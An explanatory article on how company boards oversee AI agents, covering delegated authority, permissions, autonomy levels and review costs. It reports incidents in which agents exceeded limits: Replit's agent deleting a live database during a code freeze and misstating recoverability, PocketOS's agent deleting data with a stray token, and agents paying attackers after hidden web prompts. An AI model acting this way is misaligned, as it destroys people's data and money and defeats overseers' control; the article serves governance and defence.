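# Board Oversight of Agentic AI

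## What boards oversee and what an AI agent is

Board oversight of agentic AI is the part of corporate governance in which directors set limits on the AI agents their company uses and check that management keeps to them. An AI agent (or agentic AI) is an AI system that pursues an objective by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in other systems. An agent in a retailer's customer service department might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and update the accounts, with little or no human approval. The subject mainly concerns companies that deploy agents, such as banks, insurers and manufacturers, and much less the laboratories that build them. Directors' own use of AI, to summarise board papers or prepare questions for a meeting, is a separate matter.

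### The board and management

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint a chief executive, who runs the business with a team of managers. Board structure varies by country (large German companies, for example, have a supervisory board above a management board), but the division of work is much the same everywhere. Management makes the daily decisions, while the board approves the strategy, replaces the chief executive if necessary, and answers to the shareholders for the result.

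Directors make few operating decisions, so they govern mostly by setting the terms on which other people decide. These include the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board allows it to take. A bank's board might accept a certain level of bad loans but no breaches of sanctions law. The board also sets reporting lines, so that every activity has a manager responsible for it and serious problems can be escalated, and it delegates authority, usually in a written schedule.

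Suppose a board reserves for itself any contract above $20 million. The chief executive may sign contracts up to that amount, a division head up to $1 million, and a purchasing clerk up to $5,000. No director sees the clerk's purchases. The board relies on the limit, the clerk's supervisor, and a spending report that would look odd if something went badly wrong. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, argues that agents need the same controls. It points out that no board would let a human workforce operate without reporting lines, authority limits, performance checks and a way to dismiss people. For an agent, delegated authority means the decisions and actions it may take on the company's behalf without asking.

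Boards do this work with tight limits on time and information. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes boards that meet periodically, with part-time members who depend heavily on what management chooses to show them. Many boards meet four to ten times a year, and directors prepare from a pack of papers that managers wrote. So what a board knows about any operation depends on whether management measures it and includes the measurement in the pack.

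Board papers do not always cover the agents a company uses. Sanatkumar (2026), a director of several New Zealand companies, writes in *Agentic AI* that AI often enters a company through individual enthusiastic teams, and that the board hears about it later or not at all. This is one director's impression, but it fits the way most software enters large companies.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who study a topic and report back to the full board. An audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting, internal controls and auditors. In listed companies, its members are usually independent directors, who have no management job and no important business ties to the company. When a company does business with its own directors or a controlling shareholder, the people proposing the deal may also profit from it. The OECD, an intergovernmental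 organisation whose governance principles many countries use as a benchmark, reports that many countries therefore emphasise board approval of such deals, supported by an audit committee review.

A risk committee compares the company's main risks with the level of risk the board has agreed to accept. Banks and insurers generally have a separate risk committee, while many other companies leave risk to the audit committee. Directors' legal duties also include oversight, so they can be sued for failing to monitor a serious risk.

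### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, a trained AI system that takes in text and often images and produces text in reply. The model is now usually a large language model. A model cannot send an email or move money on its own. It needs surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold, to give it tools. A tool is any function the scaffold can run at the model's request, such as searching a database, sending an email, making a payment or executing code. The model writes a request in a set format, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

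In a hypothetical example of the cycle, a manufacturer's accounts department assigns an agent to clear supplier invoices that do not match their purchase orders.

1. The agent receives the objective, together with the company's standing rules. One rule is that it may approve differences of up to $2,000.

2. The model drafts a plan: list the mismatched invoices, compare each with its order, pay the ones it can explain and query the others.

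3. It calls a tool, here a search of the purchasing system for the first invoice.

4. It reads the result. The order was for 100 valves and the supplier has billed for 120.

5. It revises the plan. The model had intended to query the invoice with the supplier, but first it looks up the warehouse record, which shows that 120 valves arrived. The extra 20 cost $900, which is inside the limit, so it approves payment.

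6. It moves on to the next invoice, and stops when the list is empty. If it meets a difference of $9,000, it hands the case over to a person.

The agent repeats steps 3 to 5, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon. It consulted the warehouse record without being told to. In conventional automation, a programmer would have had to foresee that check and write it into the script, and any invoice the script didn't cover would have gone into a clerk's queue. The agent is useful for untidy work because it can pick its own next step, but this also means the company cannot list in advance everything it will do.

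An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its decisions, actions and observations on one task. Two runs at the same objective can follow different trajectories and end with the same invoice paid. You therefore cannot tell from the payment record alone whether the agent checked the warehouse or guessed, and need to look at the trajectory to find out.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives a real example of this cycle in its tests of agents on freelance projects. Each agent worked on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. It took a screenshot, clicked or typed something, and took another screenshot to see the result. The testers found that the agents were too optimistic about their own work, so they added a critic, a second agent that opened the files and compared them with the client's brief.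 The first agent kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the project reached its spending cap, usually $50, or its 24-hour time limit. An agent can therefore stop because it has finished, because another agent has accepted its work, or because it has reached a limit that someone set beforehand.

Adding the critic turned a single-agent system into a multi-agent one. In a single-agent system, one agent does the whole task, while in a multi-agent system several agents divide the work, check each other or pass results along. A lead agent may also start new agents, called subagents, as needed. Such systems can be very large. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a November 2026 model from the AI laboratory Anthropic, describes engineering work that runs for days, with the model coordinating hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand.

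An agent's permissions are the technical access that lets it read or change particular systems, and they are easy to confuse with its delegated authority. The invoice agent has authority to approve differences of up to $2,000, but if its login to the payment system would accept a payment of any size, only the wording of its instructions keeps it within that limit. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent with authority to book travel that may also have the access to approve expenses or reassign budgets unless someone defines the constraints. A board sets or approves an agent's authority, while engineers and system administrators normally handle its permissions.

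### One exchange with a generative tool

Most office workers first used this technology as a generative tool, an AI system that produces text, code or images, which a person then decides whether to use. For example, an accounts clerk might paste an invoice and an order into a chat window, ask why they differ, and get the answer that the supplier seems to have billed for 20 extra valves. The clerk can then check the warehouse, phone the supplier, pay or ignore the answer. Nothing in the company's systems changes until the clerk acts.

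The chat window and the invoice agent may run on the same model. They differ in their scaffold, tools and permissions, so a company can turn a familiar product into an agent without buying a new model, sometimes by switching on a feature in software it already has.

Writers on governance distinguish agents from other AI systems in slightly different ways. For Evans and colleagues, ordinary AI systems respond to a prompt and stop when the task is complete, whereas agents plan, use tools and act. A more informative test is who chooses the next step and who carries it out, since the invoice agent also stops when its list is empty. Sanatkumar contrasts agents with tools that act only when asked, and compares them to junior executives who break down an objective and put the decisions in order. Sanatkumar also says that agents improve themselves, which is too strong for most agents in companies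 today. An agent may keep notes from earlier tasks and use them later, but the underlying model generally stays the same until its supplier releases a new version. Evans and colleagues warn that suppliers sometimes do this without notice. An agent's behaviour can then change even though nobody in the company has touched it.

Many systems also fall in between. A system that drafts a refund and waits for a clerk to press a button has most of the components of an agent, but a person still approves each action.

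### What agents can do in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair idea of how well agents handle whole pieces of work. It tests them on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio work and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main measure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

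In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in forty. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about two projects in five, which was still the highest published figure in early December. On the same test, Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

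Better models explain only part of this rise. The original tests allowed $30 a project, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the results page of Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. The July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added the critic. An automation rate therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and budget, and a company that uses the same model in a cheaper setup should expect a lower rate.

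The index has some large gaps for a board. It leaves out work done directly with clients, such as customer service, where Sanatkumar sees many companies start with agents. It also grades only the finished product, so an agent that took a reckless step to reach a good result would score as well as one that reached it carefully.

A manager also cannot judge which jobs are safe to hand over by how long they take a person. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate did not fall on jobs that take people longer. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would have taken a person hours.

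Tests on ordinary office work also suggest that agents are capable but not yet dependable. The research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% on the group's scoring rubric in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later round met the employee standard.

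How a company measures its agents can matter as much as the score. In the July tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, itself an AI agent, to test whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order. If management grades its agents this way, the trend reported to the board may be about right while the success rate is two or three times too high.

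## How governing an agent differs from governing a generative tool

### Paying 10,000 invoices a day

Suppose the manufacturer with the invoice agent receives 10,000 supplier invoices every working day, averaging $2,000 each. It therefore pays out about $20 million a day.

With a generative tool, a clerk opens an invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse record and asks the tool to compare them. The tool returns a comparison and, where the figures differ, a draft email to the supplier. The clerk reads both, corrects them, and decides whether to send the email or mark the invoice as ready to pay. If the invoice shows a new bank account, the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file. A supervisor then approves the clerk's batch, and the treasury department releases the money to the bank. If each clerk handles 100 invoices a day, a company that receives 10,000 a day needs 100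 clerks.

The tool can make a lot of mistakes in this arrangement without costing the company much, because a bad comparison has to get past three sets of people before it leads to a payment. The board mainly asks whether the tool is accurate enough to be worth using and whether clerks are pasting confidential data into it. The payment process is the same one the auditors tested before the company introduced the tool.

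Now suppose the manufacturer gives the whole job to an agent. This is realistic, since Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* finds that agents already do some parts of accounts payable (AP) end to end with minimal human intervention. The agent does four things, each of which removes a human check.

1. It matches each invoice with its order and warehouse record. No clerk reads the invoice, so nobody notices that a familiar supplier's bill looks odd.

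2. It queries differences with the supplier and acts on the reply. No clerk reads the email before it goes out, phones about a new bank account, or judges whether the supplier's answer is believable.

3. It approves invoices within its limits. The supervisor sees only the cases the agent hands over, and never sees the ones it should have handed over.

4. It pays, by sending an instruction to the bank. Treasury no longer releases the money, so nobody outside the accounts department looks at a payment before it leaves.

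The company can keep some of these checks, but they take time and staff. If it keeps none, the first person to notice a wrong payment will probably be an unpaid supplier or an accountant reconciling the bank statement at the end of the month, though suppliers who are overpaid are less likely to report it.

Dave Chatterjee calls an agent's output "an action already taken" in *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), published by INFORMS, an American association of operations researchers. He points out that companies buy agents to remove the human bottleneck. Companies therefore lose their usual means of catching mistakes just as they give the system more power to make them.

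### Sub-goals, sequences and other systems

Managers give an agent an objective, and the agent breaks it into sub-goals that no manager has approved. The manufacturer's objective might be to clear every mismatched invoice by five o'clock. The agent could do this by editing each purchase order to agree with its invoice. The finance director would then see a report with no mismatches, while the company paid whatever its suppliers billed. Evans and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that is told to cut customers' waiting times and starts cancelling unresolved tickets. Employees game their targets too, but a clerk who rewrites purchase orders knows that this is misconduct and has to hide it from colleagues.

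Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* describes a real case in which an assistant proposed acting on a sub-goal no one had approved. A user named Choi had set it up to watch the revenue from her company's AI courses and flag anything notable. She gave it read-only access and no authority to act. When a firm bought courses in an unusual but legitimate pattern, the assistant mistook the purchases for duplicate payments, recommended an automatic refund and staged thousands of dollars of real revenue for reversal.

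An agent also chooses the order of its steps, and each choice depends on what came before. Suppose the invoice agent may approve invoices of up to $10,000, update suppliers' details, and split an invoice when the goods arrive in two deliveries. An email gives a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent updates the record. A week later the same supplier bills $18,000 for two deliveries. The agent splits the invoice into two of $9,000, approves both and pays them into the new account. A reviewer would probably pass any one of these steps on its own, but together they send $18,000 to an unverified account without the human approval that an invoice of that size requires.

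Under the long-standing accounting practice of segregation of duties, an employee who can change a supplier's bank details may not also release payments, so a fraud or a mistake has to get past two people. An agent that does the whole job combines the two duties. The company can separate them again by giving them to different systems or keeping a person for one. It can also set rules that cover several steps at once, such as a cap on the total paid to any new account in its first month.

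The third difference is that an agent's actions directly affect other systems and companies, while a draft stays in the chat window until someone uses it. The agent's payment goes to another company's bank, its email goes to the supplier's inbox, and its change to the supplier's record feeds the purchasing and tax systems. The manufacturer can correct its own ledger with one entry, but it needs the recipient's cooperation to recover the money and cannot take back the email. A wrong change to a customer's record may be easy to undo, but other systems may already have copied it or acted on it.

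Tracing these effects is also difficult because each system keeps its own log, usually under whatever login the agent used. If three agents share a login, or an agent works through an employee's account, the bank's record contains only a valid instruction from the company. An investigator then has to match entries in the bank's log, the ledger, the email server and the agent's trajectory by time and reference number. Evans and colleagues recommend giving every agent a unique identifier, which would at least show which agent acted.

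### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a platform on which customers describe an app in plain language and an agent writes and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was nine days into building an app there when the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

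SaaStr had not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. After its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on that database. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it.

Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's explanation, in which it admitted to panicking and to "a catastrophic failure on my part". A model generates such explanations when asked, and they are weak evidence of why it acted, so an investigator learns more from the trajectory. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

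Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never be possible. The company began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its restore function, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr praised the speed of the response but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

A more serious case followed on 24 April 2026, when PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms, lost its live database. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts of the loss, so the causes are unusually clear.

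*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume, in effect a disk in Railway's data centre. It used an access token, which works as a password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's systems also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

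The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment service, kept billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. An attempted repair in a test system had disrupted live data, billing and other companies' Saturday business.

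Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf why nothing had stopped the deletion. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could change their mind. When a program sent the same command through the programming interface, the deletion took effect at once, and customers' scripts had long relied on commands running immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

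Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, also blames PocketOS, arguing that the company failed to assess its tools properly and that Cursor's dangers were well known. All three could have prevented the loss. With a generative tool, the same model might have suggested the same command, but someone at PocketOS would have had to copy and run it, as some people would have done.

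### How agents gain access, and who else can direct them

Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token was in effect a master key, because customers could not limit one to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create narrower tokens, limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest token to create had more access than the work required. They disagree partly because Railway's narrower tokens mainly restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do, so that a token for web addresses could never delete a database.

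Most excess access builds up one reasonable request at a time. The invoice agent might start with permission to read invoices and orders. It might then need email to query suppliers, write access to correct their addresses, and finally a login to the payment system. Chatterjee warns that a capability added for one workflow becomes available for every task the agent handles.

The danger lies mostly in combinations of permissions, which multiply faster than the permissions themselves. An agent with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 permissions make 6 pairs and 12 make 66. A manager who approves the twelfth permission has considered one item but created eleven new pairs, one of which may let the agent change a bank account and then pay it.

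Agents' old credentials also tend to keep working. *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System*, by Kroll, a risk consultancy that sells advice on such problems, describes credentials that never change and "ghost agents", which companies have retired or forgotten but which can still log in. Kroll says most security teams have not yet measured this risk.

Outsiders can sometimes direct an agent without a login. The agent's model reads the company's instructions and its working material as one body of text, so wording in a web page, email or invoice can affect it as if the company had written it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records two campaigns, both documented by the security firm Zscaler, in which hidden text on malicious websites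 led agents to make unauthorised payments. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, warns that a single poisoned data source can let intruders use a trusted agent to move around a company's systems.

Instructions hidden in a document might spoil a generative tool's summary, and the reader might notice, but they could lead an agent to pay an attacker. An accounts department faces more of this risk than most because it opens documents from outsiders all day. Narrow permissions help even when the agent follows the hidden instructions. If the payment system accepts only accounts that a person has verified, the agent cannot pay an attacker's account.

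Companies also acquire agents they never set out to buy. KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that vendors are building agents into platforms companies already depend on. The manufacturer's accounting software might gain an agent in a routine update. The manufacturer would set some of its permissions, but the vendor would control the model, the standing instructions and the timing of changes. Chatterjee advises asking every vendor which actions its system can take without a person and what constrains them. Evans and colleagues want contracts to include audit rights, notice of changes and clear terms on liability.

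A supplier may also use an agent. If the manufacturer's agent queries an invoice and the supplier's agent answers, it is possible that nobody at either company will read the exchange.

For the manufacturer, the two technologies compare as follows.

| | Generative tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the company controls | Who uses the tool, what data they give it, and what they do with the result | What the agent may do: its delegated authority, permissions and spending |
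| When control works | After the output appears and before anyone acts on it | Before the agent starts, through limits and testing, and while it runs |
| On what evidence | The draft itself | The trajectory, plus the records of every system the agent used |
| How reversibly | The clerk discards the draft | It varies: the company can correct its ledger alone, but needs the recipient's help to recover a payment and a separate backup to restore deleted data |
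| Who answers for it | The employee who used the output, and that person's manager | The manager who owns the agent; the vendor as far as the contract provides; the company itself, in most cases, towards outsiders |

### Are agents like junior executives?

Sanatkumar's comparison of agents with junior executives is helpful up to a point, and economists' work on delegation helps identify its limits. The classic paper is *Theory of the Firm* (1976) by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. It describes how a principal, such as a company's owner, engages an agent, such as a manager, and delegates some decisions. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of anyone who acts for someone else.) The manager knows more about the work than the owner does and may want different things.

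Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this arrangement into three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrict the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example by paying for an audit. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

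Monitoring costs money, so the maximum amount is rarely sensible. If it costs $5 for a person to review an invoice, reviewing all 10,000 costs $50,000 a day and reviewing 500 costs $2,500. Reviewing only 500 is cheaper overall unless the extra errors missed cost more than $47,500 a day, or about 0.24% of the $20 million the manufacturer pays out.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, argues that incentives, the usual way to align managers' interests with the company's, work poorly on AI agents. A manager who owns shares gains when the company does well, but an AI agent has no comparable self-interest. Giving it such an interest might make matters worse. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program built to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest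 whenever it worked for someone else.

Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem in AI agents. Incentives can discourage disloyalty, which may lead human agents to do harm, but AI agents often do harm because they cannot handle an unfamiliar task. For example, an incentive would not have helped the agent at PocketOS identify which volume held the live data.

Reputation fails as a control for a similar reason. Junior executives behave well partly because their next employer will ask about them, but an AI agent has no career to protect. Its vendor can still lose sales or face contract penalties, and the manager who owns the agent can still get a poor appraisal. The vendor can also take on the bonding by offering a warranty or agreeing to cover losses.

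Switching off an agent stops the harm it is causing, but does not deter other agents the way firing an executive warns other executives. A replacement that runs on the same model will probably have the same weakness.

Limits carry over best to agents, provided the company builds them into the agent's permissions. A junior executive who finds the key to the safe normally won't open it, and companies rely on this restraint more than they notice. Abdelwahab writes that agents often don't know which system is live, and that they tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. According to Crane, the agent at PocketOS had been given written rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules are only advisory, and that the systems a model connects to have to enforce them.

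The monitoring that companies use for employees works in part for AI agents. A company can record every step an agent takes, which is closer monitoring than a junior executive would tolerate. But Kolt points out that reviewing the work of a very fast agent is expensive, and that some of its decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. The company could use other AI agents as monitors, although these also have weaknesses. Monitoring only finds problems, so someone must also have the power to act on them.

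An agent's past performance is a less reliable basis for expanding its permissions than it looks, because that record applies only to the model, instructions and tools that produced it. SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and gain more by performing well, as a new employee would. But when the vendor replaces the model, the new one keeps the permissions granted for the old one's performance.

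Under agency law, as Kolt explains, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. An AI agent may start subagents routinely, so the company's statement of delegated authority should specify whether it is allowed to and what access the subagents receive.

The law is also unsettled about who the principal is when a vendor's agent works inside a customer's systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, reports the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal to identify the principal by considering who is involved, who supervises the agent and who can directly control it. Under this test, both the manufacturer and the vendor could be principals of the agent in the manufacturer's accounting software.

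### The case that existing controls are enough

For decades, companies have let software act without human approval. Payroll systems pay staff, and stock systems reorder parts. Some practitioners therefore see agents as more software of this kind, and think a company with narrow permissions, segregated duties, spending caps and good backups already has the controls it needs.

Amazon took roughly this position after a December 2025 outage at AWS, its cloud business. The Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages, and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with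 any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the report of a second AWS outage was false.

Amazon has an interest in blaming the configuration, and the employees were anonymous, so an outsider cannot settle every detail of the December outage. But the two accounts are compatible, because an agent can make a bad choice and also have access it should not have had.

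Evidence from other companies supports Amazon's general point. Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, writes that the most pressing problems usually come from basic implementation flaws and poor IT hygiene, and rarely from new kinds of attack on AI. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a Mandiant case in which a financial company's agent found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. A spending cap that halted the agent, which is an established control, would have limited the bill. Even Chatterjee, who wants a new discipline for governing agents, accepts that agents mostly remove a buffer against AI errors and do not create an entirely new category of risk.

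The objection is largely right about which kinds of control a company needs, but it is less convincing on whether existing controls will work, because their designers had scripts or people in mind. A script with an overly powerful token normally does no harm, since it runs only the commands someone wrote. A person with the same token has some judgement and could lose their job for misusing it. An agent can choose a command nobody wrote, and it lacks the person's reasons for holding back. The PocketOS token was just as powerful before the agent found it, and Railway's immediate deletions had worked well enough for scripts.

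Testing also differs for agents. An engineer can run a script on a set of invoices and expect it to treat similar ones the same way next month. An agent that handled those invoices correctly may take different steps with the next batch, so a test before launch provides less assurance and the company has to keep checking.

Amazon described the outage as an ordinary access problem, but its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The manufacturer may similarly already have a rule against one employee both changing bank details and releasing payments. If the rule applies only to employees' logins, someone has to extend it to the agent's.

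## Autonomy: which decisions a person still checks

The manufacturer's invoice agent could use the same model and tools whether a clerk approves every payment or nobody checks them until the end of the month. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user's involvement. They separate this from how capable the agent is and how many tools it has. An agent with access to every system in the company may have to ask before each step, while one that can only use a calculator may work unsupervised all day.

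A company can therefore choose the amount of autonomy decision by decision. The invoice agent might match invoices on its own, need a person's approval to pay a large one, and have no power to change a bank account. If management tells the board that an agent is "autonomous", the board still has to ask which decisions this covers.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each with a different role for the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has since adopted their scale and specifies stricter controls at the higher levels.

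| Level | The person's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as finding an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent plan together and split the work, and the clerk can take over any invoice |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the clerk's advice along the way |
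| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can only read its log or switch it off |

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, or each action of a given kind, before it happens. An agent that needs approval for every action is near the bottom of the scale, however capable it is, while one that needs approval only for certain kinds of action is at level 4. With a human on the loop, a person watches the results and steps in when something goes outside set limits. This arrangement is between levels 4 and 5, because the supervisor can usually correct the agent or take over a case, as well as switch the agent off.

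The scale assumes one user with one task, so a company's agent will rarely have a single level. The invoice agent could be at level 5 for matching and level 4 for payments.

An agent's level of autonomy may also be higher in practice than the company's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that this happens when people approve the agent's requests as a formality.

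### Reviewing 10,000 invoices

Suppose the manufacturer wants a person to approve every payment, and properly checking the invoice, the order and the warehouse record takes two minutes.

10,000 payments × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a day

This requires 42 full-time reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. The company needed 100 clerks before it had the agent, so it would still need fewer than half as many people. But if it also wanted a two-minute approval for each of the matching, the supplier query and the decision to pay, it would need 167 reviewers and would do better to go back to clerks.

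The company could instead keep the approvals and spend less time on each. With six reviewers, each invoice would get about 17 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the likely result "oversight saturation", in which agents produce work faster than people can review it and people start approving it by reflex. This may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

Most companies will therefore check only some payments. Assume that 500 of the 10,000 invoices are for more than $10,000 each and total $12 million of the day's $20 million, and that 20 payments a day are wrong.

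| Method | Payments reviewed a day | Reviewer hours | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of everything | 10,000 | 333 | Whatever the reviewers miss |
| Approval above $10,000 | 500 | 17 | Every wrong payment of $10,000 or less, out of $8 million a day |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 17 | On average, 19 of the 20 wrong payments |
| Exceptions only, if the agent hands over 3% | 300 | 10 | Every wrong payment the agent takes to be correct |

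Having a person check only payments above a set value covers most of the money with little work, but an agent or a fraudster can avoid the check by splitting an invoice. Applying the limit to each supplier's weekly total catches most of these splits.

Random sampling is unlikely to stop any particular wrong payment. The chance that a day's sample misses all 20 wrong payments is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over a five-day week, the chance of missing every wrong payment drops below 1%, so sampling is a good way to discover that an agent has started making mistakes.

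Reviewing only exceptions is the cheapest method, but it depends on the agent flagging work that might be wrong. Agents differ a lot in how well they do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the manufacturer's volume, the difference is 960 invoices a day, the work of four reviewers. The payment system can also pick out exceptions by rule, for example by holding every payment to a new account whether or not the agent flags it.

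The timing of checks also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when the agent paused at chosen points than when it asked for confirmation only at the end, since a mistake found late can mean redoing everything.

Using the threshold, the sample and the exceptions together would take about 43 hours of reviewers' time a day at the manufacturer, less than the work of six reviewers. All these figures assume that a reviewer who opens a wrong invoice will notice the error.

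### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

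That reading is reasonable, but Anthropic mentions others. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the change may only be users adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to test. A developer can run the code and see that it fails, whereas a payment to the wrong account looks much like any other payment.

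These data end in early 2026, and users have since become less careful about checking actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks the risky ones.

Most requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89%. Testers rejected only six commands that the check would have allowed,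 so adding their review to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers' own code was not at risk. An accountant protecting the company's money would probably do better than the testers did, but 13.6% is a low starting point.

Better information helps people decide which agent requests to approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. It asks to send a file that it has built from the raw invoice rows, though the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

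Reviewers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, with a median decision time of 16 seconds. A second group saw the user's original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and a short statement of their combined effect. They approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds. A plain log in time order lowered approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The sample was too small to establish that the clearer layout did better than the log.

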